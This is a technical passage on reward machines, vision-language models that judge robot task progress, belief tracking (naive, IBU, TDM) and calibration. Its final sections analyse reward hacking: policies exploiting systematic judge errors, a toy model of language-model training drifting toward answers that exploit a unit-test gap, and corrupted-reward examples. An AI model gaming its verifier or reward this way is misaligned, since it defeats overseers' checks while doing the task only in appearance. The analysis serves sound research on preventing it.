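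Temperature scaling corrects probabilities with a single number. A classifier usually computes a score z, called a logit, and converts it into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the score by a temperature T first:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away from 0.5. The designer chooses the temperature T that gives the best log score on labelled examples. Chen applied this method to a vision-language model that judges whether a robot has completed its task. The software compares the network's scores for "true" and "false" as the next word, and the released version uses T = 0.9, which makes the probabilities slightly more extreme.

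A modest sample is often enough because T is the only number to fit. However, the method cannot change the order of the cases or move any of them across 0.5. In Gold Mining, the best T for the six uncertain cells is 0.42, which changes 0.8 to 0.96, 0.3 to 0.12 and 0.6 to 0.72. The log score improves from −0.36 to −0.26, and the Brier score and calibration error also improve, but the model becomes more confident about the pyrite cell that misleads the robot.

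Platt scaling also fits an offset, so it can move a case's probability across 0.5. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) used a version of it on models that turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. They also tried prompt ensembles, which combine the results from several wordings of an instruction.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It maps the model's probabilities to new ones using a step function that can have any shape as long as it never decreases. The algorithm sorts the labelled cases by the model's output and starts with their true values, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no decrease remains. In Gold Mining, this changes 0.3 and 0.6 to 0, and 0.8 to 1, which is correct for all six cells. But two pyrite cells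 are weak evidence that 0.6 means "no gold" in another mine. Isotonic regression needs more labelled cases than temperature scaling because it fits many levels instead of one number.

Both methods need labelled data that the model has not trained on, because a network is often overconfident about its own training examples. The final test needs a third set. All the frames from an episode should go into the same set, since a random split would put nearly identical neighbouring frames in all three.

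Some models return only a word. Parac and Ardon compared Gemma's labels with the true ones on a small set of labelled trajectories to estimate the true- and false-positive rates for each proposition. They then used these rates to update the agent's belief.

### An early test with GPT-4o

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could replace a trained classifier. They used Traffic Light, a grid world in which an agent drives along a road to fetch a package and then returns home. If it runs a red light, it receives a penalty later. Much newer models now exist, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

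Li and colleagues drew the grid as a picture with the agent as a red triangle. In the prompt, they explained that the triangle was in one of the cells, asked "What is the color of the cell?" and requested a single word. They used the answers to track the task state in 100 fixed episodes of random behaviour, once with naive tracking and once with independent belief updating. They scored each method by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the true task state. Any logarithm below ln 0.01, or about −4.6, was raised to that level, because naive tracking gives the true state a probability of zero whenever it is wrong.

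GPT-4o did nearly as well as a classifier trained on labels from this environment, and much better than a network with random weights. But Li and colleagues did not train a policy on GPT-4o's answers, so the test does not show what an agent would have learned from them. The question was also easy, because it was about a colour in a clean drawing.

### Results on harder judgements in 2025 and 2026

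Later studies test models on harder questions about real recordings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot had succeeded at a task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.69.

Scores varied widely between tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one source but 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks, where no model did better. The models were fairly reliable when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) similarly reports that vision-language models were very reliable at listing the objects in a scene but much worse at identifying the relations between them.

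Simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning effort did not remove the errors, and a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

More recent models show a similar range. Chen tested several on 268 attempts by the SO-101 robot arm and on 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots. The table gives their balanced accuracy in per cent. Chen trained one of them, RoboJev, on 52,598 records of robot attempts, including some from the same SO-101 setting. The comparison somewhat favours RoboJev because it received ten frames from the main camera and any final views from other cameras, while the three general models received only four frames.

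| Model | SO-101 arm | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 |

RoboJev's training helped only in the familiar setting, not in the other laboratories. With the same images, the model from which Chen started scored 88.1 on the SO-101 arm and 79.4 on the second set. Navasardyan and colleagues found that all five specialised models they could compare with their original versions did worse. The Guardian model scored 0.85 on recordings whose failures came from the same kind of editing as its training data, but between 0.50 and 0.74 on the other twelve sources with both successes and failures.

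The direction of the errors also varies. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous. But when *OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by real robots, GPT-5 had a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of only 0.66, so it missed about a third of the successes. Even so, its reports of success would be unreliable early in training. If a policy succeeded in 5% of its attempts and the two rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of those reports would be correct. This is especially serious if the reports also serve as rewards.

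A model that is well calibrated in one setting can be poorly calibrated in another. On the SO-101 arm, RoboJev's expected calibration error was 0.032, compared with 0.114 for the model Chen started from. On the other laboratories and robots, RoboJev's error rose to 0.148 and its Brier score rose from 0.033 to 0.162, and it often gave successes too low a probability. Chen recommends getting labelled data from a new setting before choosing a threshold for it.

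Some recordings do not show whether the robot succeeded. Chen also collected 200 videos from public datasets, and the person who labelled them could not judge 65. RoboJev's accuracy of 93.3% on this collection was measured only on the other 135.

### A checklist before training

1. Test the model on data from the policy as well as from random behaviour, and repeat the test as the policy improves. Training can make errors rarer. In Colour Matching, a task of Li and colleagues in which a robot must touch a pillar of a named colour, the models were least certain at the distance where a touch begins to count, and trained agents could avoid the problem by moving closer. Training can also make errors more common. In Traffic Light, the agent cannot see the light while reversing, and agents with naive tracking often learned to reverse through the junction.

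2. Report sensitivity and specificity for each proposition. Gemma's average accuracy in the robot scene of Parac and Ardon was 85.7%, which hides 99.3% for "the cube is in the drawer" and 59.0% for the window. On the one task that required a closed drawer and a closed window, agents succeeded 53% of the time with Gemma's labels and 97% with true ones. When the task was to open both, they succeeded 98% of the time with either, so a poor label does not always reduce performance. (In these experiments the labels also determined the rewards.)

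3. Count the cases with the feature, not just the total. *OSCAR*'s figure of 0.66 comes from 50 successes, so its 95% margin of error is about 0.13 either way. A robot that visited cells at random would need about 2,700 steps to collect 50 examples of coffee.

4. Check calibration wherever a formula or a threshold will use the probabilities directly. The test episodes should come from the setting where the agent will work, and should play no part in training or recalibration.

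5. Score the resulting task-state belief as well as the single labels. *SkillWrapper* (2025) found that a vision-language model's labels were generally much more accurate than its robots' plans were successful, partly because one wrong truth value can make a whole plan fail. A reward machine can be just as sensitive. Over 100 steps without coffee, a sensor with a specificity of 0.99 gives at least one false alarm with probability 0.63 if its errors are independent, and a single false alarm is enough for naive tracking to record the coffee as collected. The log score of the true task state, averaged over all steps, includes the effect of such lasting errors.

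## Combining repeated judgements into a belief about task progress

An agent that consults its abstraction model at every step soon has hundreds of judgements, some of them wrong, and must combine them into one belief about the current task state. In 2024, Li and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Naive tracking treats the model's best guess at each step as true. Independent belief updating (IBU) uses the model's probabilities and assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) predicts the task state directly from the whole history.

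The choice matters because errors tend to recur. A robot that mistakes pyrite for gold will usually make the same mistake when it digs in that cell again, so its second judgement adds little to the first. A method that ignores this correlation between errors can leave the robot almost certain of something false.

### The training loop

All three methods use the same training loop and differ only in how they compute the belief. At each step t of an episode:

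1. The abstraction model M processes the agent's history hₜ and returns an output zₜ.
2. An inference rule converts the outputs so far into a belief bₜ, which assigns a probability bₜ(u) to each task state u.
3. The agent draws an action from its policy π(a | hₜ, bₜ).
4. The environment returns the true reward and the next observation. The learning algorithm uses the reward to improve the policy, and the agent adds the action and the observation to its history.

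The loop is on-policy, meaning the algorithm learns from the current policy's own experience. It gathers a batch of this experience before each update, about 32,000 steps in the three larger environments.

The ideal belief is P(uₜ | hₜ), the distribution over task states given everything the agent has observed and done. Many sequences of true states may be compatible with one history, but each leads to exactly one task state because the labelling function and the reward machine are deterministic. The probability of a task state is therefore the total probability, given the history, of the sequences that lead to it. The history already includes the agent's actions, so the policy doesn't affect this distribution, and a designer can build and test the belief separately.

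### Three ways to compute the belief

Naive tracking needs a hard label at each step, in the form of a set of propositions. It starts in the reward machine's initial state and applies the machine's transition table δ to each label:

ûₜ = δ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ)).

The tracked state û gets probability 1 and every other state gets 0, so the policy cannot distinguish a safe guess from a doubtful one. Errors can also persist. A robot that misses real gold may still register it on a later dig, but one that mistakes pyrite for gold remains in "has gold" until the episode ends.

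IBU needs a probability for every possible set of propositions σ. It goes through each earlier task state and each possible label, looks up where the machine would move, and adds up the probabilities:

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · M(hₜ)(σ), summed over all pairs (u′, σ) for which δ(u′, σ) = u.

In Gold Mining, if the robot has gold with probability b and digs in a cell where the probability of gold is p, its new belief is b + (1 − b)p. Multiplying 1 − b by p is correct only if the new label is independent of the earlier task state and the new observation gives no reason to revise the belief about earlier steps, and both conditions often fail.

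TDM needs a model that returns a distribution over task states, and it uses that output unchanged:

bₜ = M(hₜ).

The model is usually a network with memory, trained on recorded histories. At each step, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true task state. In the 2022 version of this work, Li and colleagues called the method Reward Machine State Modelling and proved that the correct belief P(uₜ | hₜ) minimises this loss. The guarantee assumes a large enough network and perfect optimisation, and covers only histories that can occur under the policy that supplies the data.

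| | Naive tracking | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output needed from the model | Hard labels | Probabilities over labels | Probabilities over task states |
| Exact data for training the model | True labels | True labels | True task states along whole histories |
| Works with a ready-made classifier | Yes | Yes | Only as one component |
| Main weakness | Cannot express doubt | Ignores links between steps | Tied to one reward machine |

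TDM's training data may be easier to obtain than the table suggests. If a designer has exact labels for every step of complete episodes, running a new reward machine on them gives the true task states. The network needs retraining for the new task, but nobody has to label the recordings again. Unrelated images would not be enough, because the task state depends on the order of events. Li and colleagues add that TDM could perform badly if some of the machine's transitions are so rare that the data hardly contain them.

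A designer can also train a second model that takes the outputs of a general classifier and corrects for the links between them. The network for Colour Matching works similarly. It predicts the propositions at each step, then combines these predictions with the history of observations to predict the task state. Li and colleagues found that this worked well with limited data because the network could also learn from the labels of individual propositions.

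### How repeated judgements mislead IBU

If the mining robot keeps digging in the cell where it puts the probability of gold at 0.3, IBU sets the robot's belief that it has gold to 0.3 after the first dig, 0.51 after the second and 0.657 after the third. After k digs, the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. But the cell yields gold at every dig or at none, so the belief should stay at 0.3.

In other tasks the link between two judgements may be weaker. If each of two digs yields gold with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the probability that at least one yields gold is

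1 − (1 − p)² − ρp(1 − p).

For p = 0.3, this gives 0.51 when ρ is 0, about 0.41 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.3 when ρ is 1. IBU always behaves as if ρ were 0.

Kitchen, another of Li and colleagues' environments, has the same problem. A cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure the dishes, stove and rubbish are dealt with before it leaves. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, independently of the others, but the robot cannot see which are done until it enters the kitchen. While the robot waits outside, a perfect model gives each chore a probability of 1/3 of being done at every step. IBU treats each step as another chance for the chore to be done, so its belief for each chore after t steps is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ.

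| Judgements | IBU: gold from the 0.3 cell | Correct | IBU: all three chores done | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The correct probability that all three chores are done is 1/27. (In the gold column, "correct" means correct given the robot's own estimate of 0.3, since the cell really contains pyrite.)

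The model in Kitchen is perfectly calibrated, because each chore is done at the start in a third of episodes. The error comes entirely from how IBU combines the judgements, so a designer who checks only the calibration of single labels would miss it.

On other tasks, IBU's probability is too low instead. Suppose a lid must stay closed for ten steps, and at each step the model gives a probability of 0.9 that it is closed. IBU puts the probability that the robot has met the condition at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the lid is either open or closed for all ten steps, the correct probability is 0.9. When judgements are positively correlated, IBU overestimates the chance that something happened at least once and underestimates the chance that it held at every step.

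Li and colleagues point out that correcting IBU by modelling all the links between the labels may require the joint distribution over every proposition at every step so far. Three chores over ten steps make 30 yes-or-no facts, which have about a billion possible combinations. TDM avoids this because it predicts only the task state, and the reward machine for Kitchen has only nine states.

### What the agents learned

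In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues trained agents in Gold Mining, Traffic Light, Kitchen and Colour Matching. They ran each method eight times in each environment. For comparison, they also trained the memory-only agent and an "oracle" agent that received the true labels. In Gold Mining, all the agents used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. In the other three environments, the agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

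Training for the networks in the three larger environments started with the 2,000 labelled episodes of random behaviour described earlier. Every method had equivalent data, and Li and colleagues tuned the training settings for each network, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

The learning curves show that TDM agents improved about as fast as the oracle and reached similar returns. Naive tracking and IBU did well in some environments and failed in others. The table summarises the behaviour that Li and colleagues observed.

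| Environment | Naive tracking | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs in the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Effective policy | Effective policy | Effective policy |

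In Gold Mining, IBU makes a second dig in the same cell look worthwhile. Each move carries a penalty of 0.02, while digging only causes a slight delay. Three digs in the 0.6 cell raise the belief to 0.94, so the robot appears to gain little by walking to another cell.

In Traffic Light, the light that the agent can't see while reversing tends to be red less than half the time, and Li and colleagues calculated a long-run figure of 0.36 for the 2022 version. The best guess for an unseen light is always "not red", so naive tracking never records a violation, however often the agent reverses through. IBU records a probability of about 0.36 after a single blind crossing, which gives the policy evidence of a possible violation. The independence assumption does little harm here because separate crossings are usually many steps apart and the light changes in between.

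Naive tracking succeeds in Kitchen partly by luck. Each chore is more likely to need doing than not, so while the agent is outside the kitchen, naive tracking treats every chore as not done. This is correct in only 8 of 27 cases, but it leads the agent to go inside, where it can see what remains. If each chore were already done with probability 0.6, naive tracking would count all three as done from the start, though this would be true in only about 22% of episodes.

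In Colour Matching, the robot must touch the correct pillar and then enter a portal, with a penalty of 0.2 for touching a wrong pillar. The robot sees nearly everything it needs and can avoid the distances at which the models are least certain, so even an unreliable belief does little harm to its performance.

Li and colleagues also tested the beliefs separately from the policies. On 100 fixed episodes of random behaviour in each environment, TDM gave the true task state a higher average log probability than naive tracking or IBU did. This was true even in Colour Matching, where all three methods supported effective policies. But the test episodes came from the same random policy as the training data, so the test did not measure how accurate the beliefs are when behaviour changes.

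The 2022 experiments partly address this. Li and colleagues trained the networks alongside the policy and then tested them on random behaviour. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they measured the total variation distance between each method's belief and a hand-made approximation of the correct belief. The forerunner of TDM came much closer to this approximation than the other two methods did.

The four sets of curves are limited evidence that TDM leads to higher returns. They do not show that a fixed TDM network, trained once on random behaviour, leads to better policies than IBU or naive tracking. In Gold Mining, instead of training a TDM network, Li and colleagues corrected IBU by hand so that it updated the belief only on the first dig in each cell. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept tuning every method's networks on exactly labelled data from the policy as it trained, to show that partial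 observability remains difficult even with almost unlimited data. Learned networks stayed fixed during policy training only in Colour Matching, where the simple methods also worked.

### Consistency and its limits

Li and colleagues call an inference rule consistent if some abstraction model lets it produce the correct belief P(uₜ | hₜ) after every history. TDM is always consistent, because the model could simply return the correct belief. Naive tracking and IBU are also consistent when the agent observes the full state, since a model could then reproduce the true labels exactly. Neither is guaranteed to be consistent in partially observed environments.

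The two-state world from earlier shows this for naive tracking, using a reward machine that moves from u⁰ to u¹ if the world is in s⁰ and then stays in u¹. From the second step onwards, the correct probability of u¹ is 0.5, but naive tracking can only give 0 or 1.

The counterexample for IBU is the same except that each observation reveals the state with probability 0.5 and is otherwise blank. Suppose the agent sees a blank and then an observation that reveals s¹. After the blank, the correct probability of u¹ is 0.5. The next observation shows that the world was in s¹ all along, so the machine cannot have moved and the correct probability falls to 0. But the machine has no transition out of u¹, so IBU keeps the probability of u¹ at 0.5 or higher, whatever the model outputs.

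The counterexample shows that IBU cannot revise its estimates for past steps. This also matters in Kitchen, where IBU counts a chore as done once the chore's proposition has held at any step. After ten steps outside the kitchen, IBU assigns a probability of 0.98 to the dishes being done. If the robot then enters and sees dirty plates, the model lowers its probability for the current step to 0, but the belief wrongly stays at 0.98, because 0.98 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

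Consistency identifies methods that could be exact with a good enough model, but it doesn't rank them when the model is imperfect. In Gold Mining, the robot observes the full state, so all three methods would be exact if its model gave 1 to the four gold cells and 0 to the rest. The actual model gives 0.6 to a cell of pyrite, and both simple methods, naive tracking and IBU, produce wrong beliefs. TDM can be wrong too if its network is poor, since it passes on whatever the network returns.

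### Why the best policy was hard to learn

These failures seem to conflict with the theorem that the abstraction model does not affect the best policy. The agents trained on true rewards, and those rewards clearly favoured better behaviour. In Kitchen, an agent loses 0.05 for opening the door and 0.05 for each chore, so one that enters and does all three chores earns 0.8 before discounting. An agent that leaves without entering earns 1/27 on average, or about 0.04. In the 2022 version of Traffic Light, an agent earns 1 for fetching the package and another 1 for returning home, or −1 for returning if it ran a red light. One blind crossing reduces the expected total from 2 to 1.28.

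There is no contradiction, because the theorem concerns the best policy that can use the full history. In the two image-based environments of 2022, Li and colleagues gave most policies only the current observation and the belief, so that they would have to rely on the belief. An agent in the foyer that has finished its chores may then see the same image as one that has never entered the kitchen. After 20 steps outside the kitchen, IBU's belief that everything is done is about 0.999, so their other input is nearly identical too. The policy can therefore hardly tell the two agents apart, even though the first should leave and the second should go into the kitchen.

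In 2024, the policies in these environments also had a recurrent memory, so the missing information was available in principle. The IBU agent still failed in Kitchen. A misleading belief can make a good policy hard to find even when one is still possible.

The value formula from Gold Mining illustrates how. With x for the robot's position and m₁ to m₆ for its six memory entries, Li and colleagues estimated the value of action a as

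Q = Σ b(u) · [Q₁(u) + Q₂(x, u, a) + (1/6) Σ Q₃(x, u, mᵢ, a)],

where the outer sum runs over task states and the inner one over memory entries. The belief weights every term. Under naive tracking, the robot is certain that it has gold after digging in the 0.6 cell, just as it is after digging up real gold. Both experiences then adjust the same entries in Q₁ and Q₂, and only the memory terms can separate them. A failed delivery of pyrite lowers the estimated value of delivering real gold, and a successful delivery of gold makes pyrite look better.

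In Traffic Light, the delay before the penalty probably adds to the problem. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining return. PPO then evaluates each action by the gaps between later outcomes and the critic's predictions. A gap k steps after the action is weighted by (γλ)ᵏ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is another PPO setting. Li and colleagues used 0.97 and 0.95, so a penalty 30 steps after a crossing has a weight of only about 9%. If the belief changes at the crossing, the critic can lower its prediction there, which immediately lowers PPO's evaluation of the action. Naive tracking does not provide this early signal. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

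The training settings may also have made memory harder to use. The recurrent networks passed error signals back through only four steps, so a policy had little chance to learn that an event 30 steps earlier was worth remembering. The TDM networks had the same limit, but they received the true task state at every step, so they could learn how it changes from one step to the next without connecting distant events. The memory-only agents' poor results therefore show how useful the reward machine was under these settings, but a recurrent agent with longer training sequences might do better.

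### Updating once per location

In Gold Mining, IBU's worst error disappears if the robot updates its belief only the first time it digs in each cell. Repeated digs in the 0.3 cell then leave the belief at 0.3, while a dig in a different cell can still raise it.

Li and colleagues tested this rule in 2022 under the name Belief Updating+. They used two versions of the mine: in one, the model had similar errors in every cell, and in the other, it wrongly suspected gold in a single cell. A parameter ε controlled the size of the errors, with the probability for each cell set to

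(1 − ε) × true value + ε × noisy value.

All methods were close to optimal when ε was zero. Naive tracking worked with small errors but failed as soon as a cell crossed the 50% threshold. A pyrite cell with a noisy value of 0.6 would cross it at an ε of about 0.83. IBU did poorly overall, usually because the robot repeatedly dug in the same cell. Belief Updating+ was much less sensitive to the errors, although it used the same probabilities as IBU.

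The rule still treats different cells as independent, but judgements about similar objects in different places may share errors. A robot that digs in both pyrite cells reaches a belief of 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, although neither contains gold. The rule also needs a list of distinct locations. A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so the designer would have to decide which views count as the same place.

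When an agent should update its belief depends on how long the fact in question lasts. The contents of a cell never change, so one update per cell is enough. A traffic light changes, so an agent that updated its belief only on its first crossing would miss a violation on the second. Li and colleagues mention a method by Hatanaka and colleagues that updates the belief only at certain intervals. This would suit facts that change between updates. In Kitchen, it would only make the error build up more slowly, because ten widely spaced updates would raise the belief as much as ten consecutive ones.

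### Learning the symbols from rewards

IBU's formula also appears in work on agents that have no trained classifier at the start. In 2023, Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, in *Visual Reward Machines*, combined a known task structure with an image network that began with no knowledge of what the symbols looked like. The network gives each symbol i a probability pₜ(i), and the machine updates its belief by

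bₜ = Σ pₜ(i) · bₜ₋₁Mᵢ,

where the belief is a row of probabilities. The table Mᵢ has a 1 in row u′ and column u if symbol i moves the machine from u′ to u, and 0 elsewhere. This is IBU in matrix form, with exactly one symbol true at each step.

This method differs from IBU in how it is trained. The formula contains only sums and products, so training can pass an error in the predicted reward back through the machine to the image network, as in DeepDFA. Suppose the network gives an empty cell a 0.3 probability of containing a pickaxe. If the agent stays there for ten steps, the machine predicts that the agent almost certainly has the pickaxe. The predicted rewards then differ from the real ones, and training lowers the 0.3 probability. When the current image clearly shows which item is present, the network can in principle learn to identify it with certainty, and the independence assumption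 does no harm.

Training cannot correct the belief in a case like Kitchen. The network's only input is the current image, so it gives the same probability each time the agent sees the same view of the foyer. Any positive probability makes the belief rise from step to step, and a probability of zero keeps it at zero, so the belief cannot stay at 1/3.

Umili and colleagues tested their method in a grid world where an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then go to a door, while avoiding lava. They first trained the image network on part of a set of 40 recorded 30-step episodes, with the reward at each step as the only label. The network could learn to predict the rewards perfectly without learning every symbol. Because the order of the two items doesn't matter, a network that consistently swaps the pickaxe and the gem predicts the same rewards. A baseline without the task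 structure predicted only 40% of the rewards correctly and almost never predicted the rarest ones. In three runs of reinforcement learning, the method also outperformed an agent with a standard recurrent network.

A consistent swap is harmless in this task, but it would cause failures if a designer reused the network in a task that needs only the gem. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) presents an algorithm that finds all such ambiguities before training. Five symbols can be replaced with one another in 3,125 ways. On average, about 27 of these left the task's outputs unchanged in the simpler group of tasks, and 6 did in tasks that also included items to avoid. The algorithm took less than a second on average, while checking every replacement took about seven minutes.

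The 2024 method also needed frequent rewards. If the agent earns a reward only for finishing a task with three items, a success shows that the last item was one of the three but not which one, and a failure shows nothing. Umili and colleagues therefore based rewards on how far the machine was from its final state. This helps the network learn, but somebody must be able to judge the agent's progress during the episode. In Gold Mining, they would have to know at each dig whether the robot had found gold.

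Over five runs per task, agents with these rewards did much better than agents with recurrent networks and came close to agents with exact labels. The experiments did not include TDM. They also did not test the hidden facts that IBU handles worst, because the current position or image determined the true symbol.

Training on many tasks can reduce the need for frequent rewards. Pannacci and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, and trained the policy and the image network on many formulas at once. They report that these rewards were enough to learn the symbols, with results close to those obtained with true labels. Variety among the tasks probably helps, because a swap of symbols that fits one task is likely to give wrong predictions in another.

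## Training when the rewards also come from the model

A poor belief can mislead an agent that trains on true rewards, but the rewards still favour the right behaviour. Often nobody can supply true rewards, because a person would have to check thousands of attempts. The designer may then use the abstraction model's judgement of whether each attempt succeeded as the reward. Training no longer corrects the model's errors. If the agent can trigger one of these errors more easily than it can succeed, training makes it better at triggering the error.

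The theorem that the abstraction model does not affect the best policy no longer applies. Li and colleagues keep the rewards fixed in their proof while the model changes, but here changing the model changes the rewards, and therefore the task. In Gold Mining, a model with a 50% threshold rewards the 0.6 pyrite cell as well as the four gold cells, so a perfect learning algorithm would pick whichever of the five gives the shortest trip.

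### When noisy rewards keep policies in the right order

Some errors are harmless. Suppose the model judges each attempt once, at the end, and gives a reward of 1 if it reports success and 0 if not. Let a be its false-positive rate, b its false-negative rate, and p the policy's true success rate. A success earns the reward with probability 1 − b and a failure earns it with probability a, so the expected reward is

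p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If a and b are the same for every policy, expected reward is linear in the success rate p. When a + b is below 1, policies that succeed more often have higher expected rewards. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, policies that succeed 80% and 60% of the time have expected rewards of 0.66 and 0.52. When a + b equals 1, all policies have the same expected reward, and when it is above 1, policies that succeed more often have lower expected rewards.

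The slope, 1 − a − b, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The best model that Navasardyan and colleagues tested for judging robot attempts had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, which gives a slope of 0.54. On assembly tasks, the same model scored 0.60, which gives a slope of only 0.20.

The ranking can change if part of the reward is exact. In the earlier example of a robot that searches sites for a part, each search carries a penalty of 0.1 and has a 0.3 chance of success, and the best plan is to search four sites. If a model with a slope of 0.7 judges the delivery, the value of finding a part shrinks by 30% but the search penalty stays the same, so the best plan for the noisy reward is to search three sites. With a slope below one third, the penalty for even the first search exceeds its apparent expected gain, and the robot learns not to search.

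The two rates must also apply to whole attempts. Suppose instead that the model checks every step, and the attempt ends with a reward of 1 at the first positive result. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 per step and independent errors, a robot that does nothing for 300 steps gets the reward 95% of the time. The chance of a false reward grows with the length of the attempt, so training favours policies that waste time.

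### Why harmless noise still slows learning

A flatter line makes good and bad policies harder to tell apart. The table shows how many attempts of each policy it takes to separate success rates of 0.8 and 0.6 by two standard errors, if the model's two error rates are equal.

| Balanced accuracy of the model | Slope | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 52 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 68 |
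| 0.77 | 0.54 | 161 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 1,240 |

False positives slow learning more than false negatives when successes are rare, as they usually are early in training. With true rewards, an agent needs about 220 attempts per policy to tell a success rate of 0.05 from one of 0.10. If the model misses 30% of successes but never reports a false one, the agent needs about 320. If the model catches every success but reports 30% of failures as successes, the agent needs about 1,490. In both cases, the average reward rises by 0.7 times any increase in the success rate, but in the second case most rewards go to failures, and the random variation in those rewards makes the increase harder to detect.

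### Correcting for known error rates

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, proposed replacing each noisy reward with a "surrogate reward" whose average equals the true reward. For a yes-or-no reward with known error rates, if r is the model's report, the surrogate is

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a report of success gets a reward of 1.29 and a report of failure gets −0.14. A real success therefore gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a real failure gets 0. This restores the balance between the value of a part and the penalty for a search. It does not make two policies faster to compare, because dividing by the slope scales up the noise as much as the difference between them.

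For rewards with more than two levels, Wang and colleagues use a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true reward, the probability of observing each possible reward. They round continuous rewards to a fixed set of levels. More levels reduce the rounding error but make the matrix larger and harder to estimate.

With three or more reward levels, noise that is the same everywhere can change which policy is best. Suppose a half-finished task is worth 0.5 and a finished one is worth 1. The model scores 80% of half-finished tasks as finished and gives 0 to 30% of finished ones. Half-finished work then earns 0.9 on average, and finished work earns 0.7. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) covers such noise. It divides the range of rewards into equal intervals and applies a confusion matrix to the intervals, so the observed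 rewards can remain continuous.

Inverting the matrix fixes the problem in the example. For the average rewards to be correct, a report of "half-finished" has to get a reward of −3.2 and a report of "finished" a reward of 1.4. However, such large corrections make the rewards vary more and increase the effect of small mistakes in the estimated error rates.

Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates in settings where the true reward is deterministic. The same action in the same state then always has the same true reward, so any variation between repeated observations must be noise. This method misses mistakes that a model makes every time. If a classifier always mistakes a certain piece of pyrite for gold, its rewards for that piece are consistent, so its estimated error rate there would be zero.

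### When errors depend on what the agent does

Suppose again that a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, except in one kind of situation where the model labels 90% of failures as successes. For a robot that inserts pegs, this might be a peg standing next to its hole and hiding it from the camera. A policy that always produces this situation never succeeds, but it scores 0.90. The policy with a success rate of 0.8 scores 0.66. Even a policy that always succeeds scores only 0.80, because the model labels a fifth of its successes as failures, so improving at the task cannot raise the score to 0.90.

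A test before training may not reveal the problem. If only 1% of the failures in the test data are of this kind, the measured false-positive rate is 0.108 instead of 0.100, which looks fine as an average over random behaviour. Training then changes the behaviour until failures of this kind become typical.

Training large language models on mathematics and programming raises the same difficulty. A verifier, such as a set of unit tests or a second model, checks several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that pass more common. Unit tests that leave out a case pass the same wrong program every time, so this error depends on the type of answer and isn't random.

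A toy calculation shows how such an error can develop. At the start, about 5% of answers are correct and pass with probability 0.8. Another 1% exploit a gap in the verifier and pass with probability 0.9. The rest are ordinary wrong answers, which pass with probability 0.1. Each round of training reweights each type's share of the answers in proportion to its pass rate.

| Rounds of training | Pass rate | Correct answers | Answers that exploit the gap |
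|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 80% | 75% | 22% |
| 10 | 84% | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 87% | 32% | 68% |
| 30 | 89% | 13% | 87% |

Training at first greatly increases the share of correct answers, because they pass eight times as often as ordinary wrong ones. It then slowly replaces correct answers with exploits. The pass rate rises throughout, so a designer who sees only the pass rate cannot tell when to stop. Without the 1% of exploits, the share of correct answers would approach 100%, even though the verifier would still pass some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

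### Results on corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analysed errors of this second type in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns it into the reward the agent observes. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the function. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another is an imaginary household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reward.

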